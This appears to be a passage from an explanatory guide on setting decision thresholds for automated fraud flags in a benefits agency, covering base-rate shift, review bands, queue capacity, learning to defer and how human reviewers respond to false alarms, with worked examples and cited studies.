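The agency can't make the correction without the new base rate, and it doesn't know what share of this year's claims are improper until someone has checked them. A random audit measures the share directly but takes staff time. Statisticians have devised methods that take less staff time and use only the scores of unchecked claims. They call the situation label shift because the mix of labels (here "improper" and "sound") changes while the kinds of claims under each label stay the same.

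The simplest method starts from the share of claims that the system flags. That share is a blend of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, weighted by how common each kind of claim is, so the agency can solve for the base rate:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the invented agency flags 9.07% of this year's claims. It can estimate the base rate without opening any files. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 8.74% leaves 0.33%, and dividing that by the difference between the detection rate of 74% and the false-alarm rate gives a base rate of 0.5%.

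A different method uses every score. The agency averages the uncorrected scores and takes the result as a provisional base rate. It then corrects all the scores to match that rate, averages them again, and repeats until the average stops changing. The repetition is necessary because the uncorrected scores are biased towards the old base rate. If the true share fell from 2% to 0.5%, the first average would be about 1.7%.

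Both methods need a lot of claims. With 100,000 claims, the base rate estimated from the flagged share has a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points from chance alone, which is small enough to distinguish 0.5% from 2%. With 10,000 claims, the standard deviation is about 0.44 points, and an agency could hardly distinguish 0.5% from zero. Small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate also matter. If the true false-alarm rate were 9% instead of 8.74%, the flagged share of 9.07% would imply a base rate of about 0.1%.

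### When the claims themselves change

Label shift is a convenient assumption, but benefits agencies have several reasons to doubt it. A claim that was improper last year can be sound under new rules. New claimants may be honest people whose files are unlike any in the model's training data. People who commit fraud may learn which patterns the system flags and avoid them.

Suppose the base rate in the invented agency falls to 0.5%, but a wave of redundancies brings in honest claimants with irregular earnings, which raises the false-alarm rate from 8.7% to 10%. The system flags 10,320 claims. The agency still assumes the old false-alarm rate, so it calculates a base rate of 2.4% and concludes that improper claims have become more common, when they have fallen by three-quarters. It then lowers its threshold, which sends even more of the new claimants to review.

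Adaptive fraud can be harder to spot because the usual figures may barely change. Suppose the base rate doubles from 2% to 4%, while better-disguised claims cut the hit rate from 74% to 40%. The agency then flags 1,600 improper claims and 8,390 sound ones. Its queue shrinks slightly from 10,050 files to 9,990, its precision rises from 15% to 16%, and its estimated base rate is 1.9%. But the number of improper claims it pays rises from 520 to 2,400.

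The agency can check the label-shift assumption at little expense by estimating the base rate at several thresholds. Under true label shift, the estimate should be about the same at each one. If the disguised claims still form a bell curve of the same width, but its centre has moved from 2 to 1.1, the flagged share at a threshold of 0.01 implies a base rate of 2.6%, while the share at 0.10 implies 1.5%. With 100,000 claims, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Unlike a random audit, however, this check can miss some changes in the claims, because they affect the flagged shares in the same way as a change in the mix.

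*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* offers a partial remedy. It treats each class as a collection of hidden subclasses and assumes that only the proportions of the subclasses change. In a benefits agency, improper claims might include overstated rents, undeclared partners and stolen identities. If stolen identities became more common, improper claims as a whole would look different, but each subclass would look the same, so the method could still work. It would not work for a kind of fraud that did not exist when the agency built its score. The experiments used synthetic and remote sensing data, where nobody is trying to evade the classifier.

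Hospitals faced a sudden change of this sort in the spring of 2020. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial program, scores patients' risk of sepsis. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, using a fixed threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April after nurses complained that there were too many.

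Part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling elective operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. But even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would make only 14%, well short of 21%. The 43% increase in the total number of alerts must have come from the patients who were in the hospital.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we cannot tell whether the additional alerts were false alarms. If sepsis had simply become more common, a fixed threshold would have produced more alerts, and a higher proportion of them would have been correct. If COVID-19 produced the same vital signs and blood results in patients without sepsis, the false-alarm rate would have risen. Both may have happened. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of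 resources, so the nurses' complaints do not establish that the alerts were false.

No correction for the base rate can decide what should count as a hit. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, studied 431,017 stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. They found sepsis associated with the COVID-19 virus in 1.5% of all stays and in 28.2% of stays where the patient had tested positive for the virus, and presumed bacterial sepsis in 7.1% of all stays. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals had built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection. An alert for a patient with viral sepsis is a hit if its purpose is to find sepsis of any kind, but a false alarm if its purpose is to find patients who need treatment for bacteria.

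Mortality from viral sepsis also changed during the study, falling from 33.4% in the first quarter to 14.9% in the last, while mortality from bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. So the harm from missing a viral case may have changed along with the frequency of such cases. A benefits agency could face a similar problem after a change in the law, when the number of improper claims, what they look like and the amount lost on each all change in the same month.

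### Why a better system can produce worse flags

Skilled operators can also lower the base rate. When they control a complex system, they prevent many of the events that its warnings are meant to detect. The events become rarer, so a warning of unchanged quality is less likely to be right. Meyer and Bitan (2002) showed this in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, using a simple model of yes-or-no warnings and an experiment on a process control task.

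Their operators were people, but the same arithmetic applies to a program that flags its own possible mistakes. Suppose a benefits system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. Its confidence flags have the invented agency's hit rate of 74% and false-alarm rate of 8.7%. They catch 3,700 of the 5,000 errors but also mark 8,300 correct decisions, so precision is 31%. The supplier then improves the system until it gets only 1% wrong. At the same two rates, the flags catch 740 errors and mark 8,650 correct decisions, so precision drops to 8%.

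The number of errors that get past both the system and the flags has fallen from 1,300 to 260, but reviewers would probably feel that the system had got worse, since eleven of every twelve files they opened would now contain no error. An agency that compared two suppliers by the precision of their error flags could easily buy the less accurate system.

The hit rate may fall after the improvement, though. A supplier is likely to fix the obvious errors first, such as misread payslips that were blurred, and the program may have no sign that anything is wrong in the errors that remain. If the hit rate fell to 50%, the flags would catch 500 of the 1,000 remaining errors and precision would be about 5%. The agency would still be better off than before, with 500 undetected errors instead of 1,300, but it would be paying for more than 9,000 reviews to find 500 errors. It would have good reason to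 set the threshold again.

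## When should a person decide, and how many cases can a team take?

A person should decide a claim when a review costs less, on average, than any decision the system could make alone. So far, the invented agency's system could only pay a claim or flag it for review, and the agency's reviewers never made mistakes. If the system can also refuse claims, the agency needs a second threshold. Both thresholds change if reviewers make mistakes or run out of time.

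### Two thresholds

Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being improper. With perfect reviewers, the agency's three options have these average costs:

- Paying automatically costs £1,000 × *p*.
- Reviewing costs £40.
- Refusing automatically costs £4,000 × (1 − *p*).

Paying is cheapest up to the agency's existing threshold of 0.04. Refusing becomes cheapest when £4,000 × (1 − *p*) falls below £40. This happens when fewer than one claim in 100 is sound, so the upper threshold is 0.99. Claims between the two thresholds go to human review.

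An agency with no reviewers would switch from paying to refusing at 0.8, where either choice loses £800 on average. A review is worth most there, because it replaces an £800 loss with a £40 fee.

Engineers know this as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and withheld decisions in 1970. They say the machine "rejects" a case when it declines to decide, not when it refuses a claim. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form, which is to hold a case back when the expected loss from the machine's decision is at least the loss from holding it back. If both kinds of error carry a loss of 1 and holding back carries a loss of *c*, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that the machine should decide when the probability is below *c* or above 1 − *c*. With *c*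 at 0.2, it decides below 0.2 and above 0.8.

The agency's band is lopsided because its two errors are not equally serious. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an equivalent method that picks two points on the ROC curve, one for each threshold. For the agency, the likelihood ratio is 2.04 at the lower point and 4,851 at the upper one. Only about one of the 100,000 claims would have evidence strong enough to score above 0.99.

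Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong. The agency doesn't need every score to be exact, because a claim goes to the same reviewer whether its probability is 0.2 or 0.6. But errors near the upper threshold are expensive. If claims scored 0.99 are really improper only 95% of the time, each automatic refusal costs £200 on average instead of £40. Only one claim in 100,000 scores this high, so the agency could hardly gather enough of them to check what share are really improper.

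The band also depends on whose losses the agency counts. If it counted only the official's time handling a complaint, and so priced a wrongful refusal at £40, it would have no reason to review any claims. It would automatically pay every claim below about 0.038 and refuse the rest, including thousands of sound ones.

### Presumed admit and presumed reject

American law schools have long used two thresholds, but they treat the decisions outside them as presumptions. Swets and colleagues describe an admissions index that predicts an applicant's first-year grades from their undergraduate grades and standard test score. Applicants above the upper threshold are "presumed admits", and those below the lower one are "presumed rejects". Members of the admissions committee study the applications in between more closely, considering factors the index omits, such as how strict the grading is at the applicant's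 college.

The committee can overturn either presumption, for example by rejecting a presumed admit who earned high marks in very weak courses or accepting a presumed reject who has done extraordinary graduate work. Somebody therefore has to look at every file at least briefly, so the thresholds save less time than automatic decisions would. An agency could treat a very high suspicion score the same way, as a presumption for the reviewer to test.

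The University of Virginia's law school later added some of the committee's considerations to the index, including the average test score of applicants from the same college and the average grades of that college's law school applicants. The index's correlation with first-year grades rose from 0.41 to 0.48. If a benefits agency's reviewers keep looking up the same fact, the agency could likewise add it to the automated system, leaving reviewers with fewer doubtful files.

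### When reviewers make mistakes

Now suppose that the agency's reviewers catch 80% of the improper claims they read and wrongly refuse 2% of the sound ones. A review then has three costs:

1. The official's time costs £40.
2. The reviewer misses one improper claim in five, which adds 0.2 × £1,000 × *p*, or £200 × *p*.
3. The reviewer refuses one sound claim in 50, which adds 0.02 × £4,000 × (1 − *p*), or £80 × (1 − *p*).

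These add up to £120 + £120 × *p*. The lower threshold is where this equals the cost of paying automatically:

1,000*p* = 120 + 120*p*, so *p* = 120/880 = 0.136

The upper threshold is where it equals the cost of refusing automatically:

4,000(1 − *p*) = 120 + 120*p*, so *p* = 3,880/4,120 = 0.942

The band has narrowed at both ends and now runs from about 0.14 to 0.94. Calculating the thresholds with one kind of mistake at a time shows which kind moves each end.

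| Reviewers | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Never err | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Miss 20% of improper claims | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Wrongly refuse 2% of sound claims | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Make both mistakes | 0.14 | 0.94 |

Wrongful refusals account for most of the cost of review at the lower end because nearly all the claims there are sound. If each wrongful refusal costs £4,000, a 2% error rate adds almost £80 to the cost of reading a sound file, twice the cost of the official's time.

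Sending more claims to these reviewers would therefore make matters worse. At the new threshold, they read about 3,100 files, stop 785 improper claims and wrongly refuse 42 honest people. At the old threshold of 0.04, they would read 10,050 files and stop about 400 more improper claims, but would also wrongly refuse about 130 more honest people. The total cost would be £1.90 million, compared with £1.51 million at the new threshold and £2 million with no review. The saving from review would therefore fall from about £490,000 to about £100,000.

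An official who chooses the longer queue out of caution would put more honest claimants at risk, because these reviewers can refuse payments as well as confirm them. Each honest claimant who is flagged could be wrongly refused a payment that would otherwise have been made automatically.

The calculation assumes that reviewers err equally often at every score. If they do worse on borderline files, the band should be narrower still. But even poor reviewers can justify some band, because at a score of 0.8, where the system's own decisions are most expensive, a review is worthwhile as long as the reviewers' catch rate exceeds their wrongful refusal rate by more than five percentage points.

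### Without automatic refusal

A law or policy that forbids automatic refusal removes the upper threshold. Every case above the lower threshold then goes to a person, as happens with DWP's advances model. The lower threshold does not change, because it depends only on the choice between paying and reviewing.

The ban on automatic refusal costs the invented agency almost nothing. With fallible reviewers, it affects about 20 of the 100,000 claims, those scoring above 0.94. Reviewing these claims instead of refusing them costs about £2,000 more, including the cost of the reviewers' mistakes. With perfect reviewers, the difference is about £16. An agency that says it needs automatic refusal to stay within its budget must therefore have a much better score or a much higher base rate, or put a much lower price on wrongful refusals.

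### What a bigger review budget buys

Many organisations start from the number of reviews they can carry out rather than from the consequences of errors. Muric and Minton (2026) take this approach in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. Their system gives each case a calibrated probability of being positive. It labels cases below the lower threshold negative and those at or above the upper threshold positive, and sends the rest to a reviewer who is always right. They look for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results within a fixed limit on the number of reviews.

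Muric and Minton describe their formula for "best" as the expected number of correct decisions, but it counts only true positives. It counts them equally whether a person or the system finds them, so the upper threshold has no effect on the total. If "positive" meant "improper", an agency could maximise the total with hardly any reviews by refusing every claim. Muric and Minton say that users can count all correct decisions instead, and they report their main results with a measure called F1, which penalises false positives. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by that same number plus the false positives and the misses.

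The simulations drew 10,000 scores at a time, mostly close to 0 or 1. They covered 30 values for each of two thresholds, making 900 pairs, with 100 runs per pair. When half the scores clustered near each end, the best F1 with 20% of cases reviewed was about 0.93.

The gains shrink quickly after the first fifth of cases. The score distribution they used implies an F1 of about 0.88 with no review, so reviewing the first fifth adds about five points. Reviewing the next fifth would add about three. Precision rose sharply with a little review and then levelled off, while the hit rate climbed more gradually. Chow found the same pattern in 1970. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies his result to physical measurements, notes that the first cases held back reduce errors the most.

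The choice of F1 affects the results more than Muric and Minton's explanation suggests. They found that reaching a given F1 took much more review when most scores were near 0 than when most were near 1, which they attributed to less confident predictions. But their two skewed distributions are mirror images, so the system is equally confident in both. F1 ignores correct negatives, which make up most of a population with scores near 0. A benefits agency has such a population, and paying sound claims promptly is a large part of its job, so F1 would be a poor guide for it.

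Muric and Minton also applied the method to their own company's program for deciding whether two records refer to the same thing. It reached an expected F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed. They had no correct answers to check against, so they calculated this figure by assuming that the program's probabilities were accurate. An overconfident program would score even better on such a test, so the result shows that the method runs on real scores but not that the program is accurate.

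In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) starts by having managers set one limit on the share of automatically approved cases that may be fraudulent and another on the share of automatically blocked cases that may be legitimate. The system may decide cases in a score range alone only when checked cases support the claim that its errors stay within the limit. Analysts decide the rest, and if the approval and blocking ranges overlap, the system stops blocking. In simulations on three financial-crime datasets, people still had to review 24% to 46% of all cases, including audits of cases the system had decided. Few benefits agencies could staff that, and the invented agency would have to review at least 24,000 claims.

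### A team that can review 5,000 claims

Suppose the invented agency again has perfect reviewers, but only enough for 5,000 claims. Its best threshold of 0.04 produces 10,050 flags. If the agency doesn't refuse claims automatically, it should raise the threshold to about 0.086 so that its reviewers check the 5,000 claims with the highest scores, where each review saves the most.

The share of improper claims flagged falls from 74% to 59%, so the agency pays about 290 more improper claims. Its total cost rises from £922,000 to about £1.01 million, even though it spends half as much on reviews. Precision also rises, from 15% to 24%, which might look like progress in a monthly report.

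At a threshold of 0.086, the agency acts as if a review cost £86, which is £46 more than its actual cost. Economists call this £46 a shadow price, the amount the agency would gain from being able to do one more review. If a review takes an hour, the agency should therefore be willing to pay up to £86 for an hour of overtime. The gain shrinks as the team grows. The first 5,000 reviews save an average of £237 each before subtracting the cost of the official's time, and the next 5,050 save an average of £58. Any further reviews would cost more than they saved.

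If the reviewers are the fallible ones, a limit of 5,000 files makes no difference, because the agency should send them only about 3,100. Even if the agency treated reviewing time as free because the wages are already paid, the threshold would be 80/880, or about 0.091, and the team would still have a little time to spare. Below that score, the reviewers' wrongful refusals would do more harm than their catches would do good.

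### Queues

A threshold that produces exactly as many flags as the team can review leaves no slack, and without slack the queue grows. Suppose the team works 250 days a year and can review 20 files a day. Flags arrive at random, some files take longer than others, and we treat the whole team as one fast reviewer. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from flag to decision, in days, is

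1 / (files the team can review a day − flags a day)

| Flags a day | Share of capacity used | Average time to a decision | Average number of open files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1 days | 1 |
| 16 | 80% | 0.25 days | 4 |
| 18 | 90% | 0.5 days | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 day | 19 |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 days | 99 |
| 20 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 18 flags a day to 19.8 increases the work by 10% but makes the delay ten times as long. On quiet days the team runs out of files, and it can't recover that idle time on busy days. The backlog therefore tends to grow when flags arrive, on average, as fast as the team can review them.

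The agency can leave its review team some slack and still flag almost as many improper claims. If it raises its threshold from 0.086 to about 0.095, it gets 18 flags a day instead of 20, and the share of improper claims it flags drops only from 59% to 57%. An honest claimant under review then waits half a day on average, whereas at the lower threshold the wait keeps growing.

A large rise in the base rate would use up the team's spare capacity, though. If the share of improper claims rose from 2% to 8% and the agency kept flagging at the level of evidence that used to give a score of 0.086, it would get about 33 flags a day, 13 more than the team can review. After 60 working days, a newly flagged claimant would be behind about 800 others and would wait about 40 working days.

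### When flagged cases cannot wait

Benefits claims can wait in a queue for review, with some hardship to the claimants, but bank transfers often can't. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud checks on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If nobody has decided by then, the payment goes through and the bank can't reverse it.

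With the alert threshold fixed, the share of alerts that expired before anyone resolved them rose from 2% with six analysts to 19% with five, 59% with four and 77% with three. Three analysts therefore resolved only 23% of the alerts, although there was enough work for about five, which would suggest that three could handle 60%. The analysts took the oldest alert first, and a likely reason for the shortfall is that they often started on a transfer with only a few minutes left and ran out of time.

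A second rule raised the threshold as the queue lengthened. With three analysts, only 12% of its alerts expired. It stopped 40% of the money at risk before the victim's transfer went through, compared with 24% for the fixed rule.

However, the share of money finally lost was nearly the same under both rules, at 31% with the adjustable threshold and 32% with the fixed one. The fixed rule also blocked the highest-scoring transfers automatically, and it reduced losses by stopping thieves from passing stolen money on. That benefit depends on every bank using the same rule, as the simulated banks did. With six analysts, the fixed rule was clearly better, with 12% lost against 22%. Early runs suggested that the adjustable rule was better with four analysts, but Zeimarani and colleagues could not confirm this when they repeated the test on ten new simulated worlds. A shortage of analysts therefore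 removed the fixed rule's advantage, but the tests did not establish that the adjustable rule was better.

The timing of shifts made a larger difference. With the same total hours, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired when analysts' shifts were spread evenly over the day, compared with 2% when shifts followed the flow of payments. All these figures depend on assumptions about the analysts, for which Zeimarani and colleagues found no public data. They assumed that a review typically takes six minutes, that analysts stop 50% to 85% of the fraudulent transfers they check, depending on the type of fraud, and that they wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate ones.

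A benefits agency could also adjust its threshold to the length of its queue, but it would have to defend the result. Two people with identical claims scoring 0.09 might be treated differently because one applied on a quiet Tuesday and the other after a bank holiday.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule sends a case to a person when the system's confidence is low, regardless of whether the person would do better. Suppose a system gives its decision on a self-employed claimant's income a 70% chance of being right, and the only available reviewer gets such cases right 60% of the time. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the system should still decide the case.

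Learning to defer is a family of methods in which a program estimates how likely the system and each named reviewer are to be right about a case, then gives the case to whichever has the highest chance.

This simple version fails when there are several reviewers. As *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out, if one fraud analyst is better than all the others at everything, the program will send her every case. She should get the cases her colleagues are most likely to get wrong. Suppose Anna is right about 95% of rent files and 90% of self-employment files, while Ben is right about 90% and 60%. There is one file of each kind, and each reviewer has time for one. If Anna takes the rent file, where she is strongest, and Ben takes the other, they make 1.55 correct decisions on average, compared with 1.8 if they swap.

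Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system that assigns fraud alerts in this way. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that each application is fraudulent.
2. A second model learns from past reviews how likely each analyst is to be right about a given application. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, whereas most earlier methods needed every analyst's.
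3. A solver assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, looking for the best total result without exceeding anyone's workload.

The test used computer-generated applications to open bank accounts. They were modelled on real ones, and 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine synthetic analysts and the classifier each handled about a tenth of the alerts. The table gives the average cost of errors per 100 alerts for the middle of three cost settings, in which a missed fraud counts as 1 and a wrongly rejected customer as 0.057. The columns differ in how many legitimate applications the alert system flagged.

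| Who decides the alerts | 5% of legitimate applications flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: reject them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| An earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Alves and colleagues' system | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report that their system reduced costs compared with random assignment by about 15% with fewer alerts and 9% with more. The average reduction across all six combinations of costs and alert volumes was 8.4%. The system clearly beat the earlier method in five of the six. In the sixth, where wrongly rejecting a customer had the lowest cost and there were fewer alerts, it did no better than random assignment. The second model's rankings of who would be right were worse than chance there.

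These costs leave out the analysts' wages, and the experiment fixed everyone's share of cases in advance, so it tests only who should get which case, not how many cases people should review. The analysts were also synthetic, and each one's errors followed a formula based on the details of the application. A model can learn that kind of pattern, but real officials may be less predictable. Data on real officials are scarce. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) describes a larger test set, with 50 analysts and 300 scenarios, but it is synthetic too.

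Alves and colleagues point out that if the program gives the hardest files to the best analyst, her error rate will rise, and a manager who compares error rates may conclude that she is getting worse. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some cases picked at random. This would allow a fair comparison and show whether anyone's accuracy had changed since the program learned it.

Accuracy can also change within a day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a program that accounts for how many cases a person has already handled and keeps their total workload within set limits. In one example, the simulated person starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100% and then tires until accuracy approaches 70%. With the same share of cases sent to people, the program made more correct decisions than methods that assumed constant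 accuracy. The tests used image datasets and simulated fatigue, so they show that the method can make use of a decline in accuracy if real reviewers have one.

Suppose the invented agency's reviewers, when tired, catch 60% of improper claims instead of 80% and wrongly refuse 4% of sound ones instead of 2%. A review then costs £200 + £240 × *p*, and the review band narrows from 0.14–0.94 to 0.26–0.90. A claim scoring 0.20 should go to a reviewer in the morning, but late in the afternoon the agency would do better to pay it at once. The agency could also hold the claim until the next day, which Zhang and colleagues' program can't do because it must settle each case as it arrives.

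## How do people respond to flags?

People respond to a flag more slowly, or not at all, when most earlier flags were false. The fallible reviewers in the previous section's example caught 80% of the improper claims they read at every threshold. Laboratory studies of alarms suggest that real people are less consistent, because their behaviour changes with the quality of the alarms. If benefits reviewers are similar, moving the threshold also changes how carefully they check the flagged claims.

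### The cry-wolf effect

In the cry-wolf effect, people become slower or less willing to respond after repeated false alarms. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty and colleagues gave participants a tracking task and interrupted it with warnings. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick responses to the warnings. Participants responded quickly when the warnings' precision was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low precision, their response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow.

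The participants responded slowly, but their strategies were close to the best possible for the payoffs. They lost money if they neglected the main task, so they had good reason to finish what they were doing before checking a warning that was probably false. Reviewers who skim flagged files may also be responding sensibly to incentives, for instance if their employer judges them by the number of files they close.

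Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people respond to alarms. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy.

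Psychologists call the majority's behaviour probability matching, and it is usually wasteful. If one alarm is worth answering, so are all the others that look the same. In the invented agency, a review costs £40 and, because 15% of flags are right, saves about £147 on average, so the reviewers should check every flagged file properly. If they checked a random 15% and passed the rest unchecked, they would catch only about 220 of the 1,480 improper claims in the queue.

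A benefits reviewer can't ignore a flag completely, because the file stays in the queue until someone closes it, but they can close it without much checking. Control-room engineers have a similar range of choices. In Stanton's *Alarm initiated activities*, they report quickly deciding whether to ignore an alarm, monitor it, deal with it superficially or investigate it. Even when they think an alarm may need investigation, they may first try to clear it to see what happens. An agency that records only when each file was closed can't tell whether the reviewer investigated the flag or checked it superficially.

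### Compliance and reliance

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance (acting when a warning comes) and reliance (relaxing when there is none). False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, while misses should mainly reduce reliance. A lower threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so it should make people comply less and rely more.

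In an experiment by Meyer, students sorted items in a simulated production task with the help of a yes-or-no warning. They partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings, but kept responding to worthless ones throughout. These were especially hard to ignore when the display merged the warning with the information the students were judging. An agency that prints the suspicion score across the top of a claim form may create the same difficulty for its reviewers.

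*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that a lower threshold can help. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, while a small display in the corner of the screen showed nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and an imperfect alert warned of those on course to come too close. Twelve pilots had alerts with as many false alarms as misses, and another 12 had alerts with four false alarms for every miss.

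| | Equal false alarms and misses | Four false alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|
| d′ of the yes-or-no alert by itself | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| d′ of the pilots with the alert | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Tracking error | 274 | 245 |

Wickens and Colcombe attribute the better tracking to reliance. With fewer misses to worry about, the pilots could spend less time watching the traffic display. The pilots with more false alarms also took longer to respond in some conditions, which is a mild cry-wolf effect. The delay may have helped them, since a conflict is easier to judge as the aircraft get closer.

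Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge that the large gain in the pilots' accuracy remains partly unexplained. The comparison is also between two small groups in separate experiments. Wickens and Colcombe contradict themselves about the mechanism, too. In their results section, they report high reliance on the yes-or-no alert in the second experiment, but in their discussion, they say reliance was lower than in the first.

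About half the aircraft were on conflicting courses, so about 70% of the alerts in the second experiment were true. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about extending their result to systems with rare events, in which most alerts may be false. The invented agency has such a system, with a precision of 15%.

An agency that pays unflagged claims automatically also gains little from greater reliance. Its reviewers never see the unflagged claims, so a lower miss rate can't free their attention as it freed the pilots'. A lower threshold only gives them more files to review, with a higher proportion of false flags among them.

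### When is an aid worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They defined reliability as the share of all events that the aid judges correctly, and compared people's performance with and without aids in earlier experiments. The line they fitted to 35 comparisons crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval, 63% to 77%).

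That figure is less solid than the interval suggests. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis with a finer measure, the size of the difference in each comparison. Wickens and Dixon had scored each comparison mainly by whether the difference was statistically significant. Rein and colleagues put the crossover point at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies had found any harm, and without those two the data would contain no crossover point. Both studies came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

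One of the two studies contrasts with Wickens and Colcombe's findings on pilots. It found that false alarms did more harm than misses at low reliability. The study compared two aids in a flight task, each right 60% of the time. The first never missed an event but raised a false alarm in 80% of the harmless cases, and it reduced performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures. The second never raised a false alarm but missed 80% of the events. It reduced performance by about one standard deviation on one measure and may have slightly improved it on the other.

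The 70% and 65% figures aren't much use to a benefits agency, because almost any system is reliable by this definition when the condition is rare. The invented agency's system scores 91%, but only 14% if we leave out the sound claims that it correctly passed. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft. It scored above 65% when they counted a large set of correct passes, and below 65% when they counted none.

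They also looked for a minimum precision but found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and its benefit, so the research gives agencies no general minimum to aim for. This doesn't contradict Getty and colleagues, who measured how quickly people responded.

### Setting one threshold for two judges

The best threshold for a machine alone is generally not the best for the machine and its human monitor together. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed this with a signal detection model in which both observe the same process through noisy, partly correlated evidence. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the machine the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could greatly improve the pair's performance by taking the person's workload into account.

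Suppose the invented agency's reviewers never refuse a sound claim, but check less carefully as the proportion of false flags rises. At a threshold of 0.04 they catch 60% of the improper claims in their queue, and at 0.10 they catch 85%. (Both catch rates are invented.)

| Threshold | Files reviewed | Precision | Improper claims in queue | Improper claims stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
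| 0.04 | 10,050 | 15% | 1,480 | 890 | £1.51m |
| 0.10 | 4,290 | 26% | 1,120 | 950 | £1.22m |

With the stricter threshold, the system flags 360 fewer improper claims, but the agency stops 60 more improper claims and saves about £290,000. The stricter threshold would stop more improper claims whenever the share that reviewers caught in the long queue was less than about three-quarters of the share they would catch in the short one.

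*Do we really need more stages?* reports a similar reversal in an experiment where participants handled alarms while doing another task. With a yes-or-no alarm, the person and machine together had fewer misses when the threshold was strict than when it was lenient, even though the strict alarm missed more by itself.

Agencies shouldn't expect staff to find the right threshold by trial and error. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, reports experiments in which participants set the threshold of a detector that marked products as faulty or intact. All of them knew the payoffs and the probability of a fault. Some also saw the detector's hit and false-alarm rates, and others saw the probability of a fault after each kind of signal. No group found the best settings, but those who saw the probability of a fault after each signal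 came closest. So a manager who has to adjust a threshold should at least see the precision at each setting.

### How much better could the pair be?

A person and a machine can do better together than either alone if they make different mistakes. The best way to use a yes-or-no flag is to require less evidence of the condition when the flag is present and more when it is absent. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement, sets out the method for cases where both kinds of error are equally harmful:

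1. Find the probability *P* that the condition is present, given what the machine has signalled.
2. Accept that the condition is present only if the likelihood ratio of the person's own evidence exceeds (1 − *P*)/*P*.
3. Calculate the pair's hit rate by averaging the person's hit rates under the lenient and strict standards, weighted by how often the machine flags a case with the condition. Do the same for false alarms.

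Suppose half of all cases have the condition, and the person and the machine each have a d′ of 2, so each is right 84% of the time. After a flag, *P* is 0.84, and the person should accept the flag unless their own evidence favours the condition's absence by more than about 5.3 to 1. Without a flag, they should conclude that the condition is present only if their own evidence favours it by more than about 5.3 to 1. If the person follows both rules, the two together are right 90% of the time.

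The supplement also gives an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar (2021):

combined d′ = √(person's d′² + machine's d′² − 0.3 × person's d′ × machine's d′)

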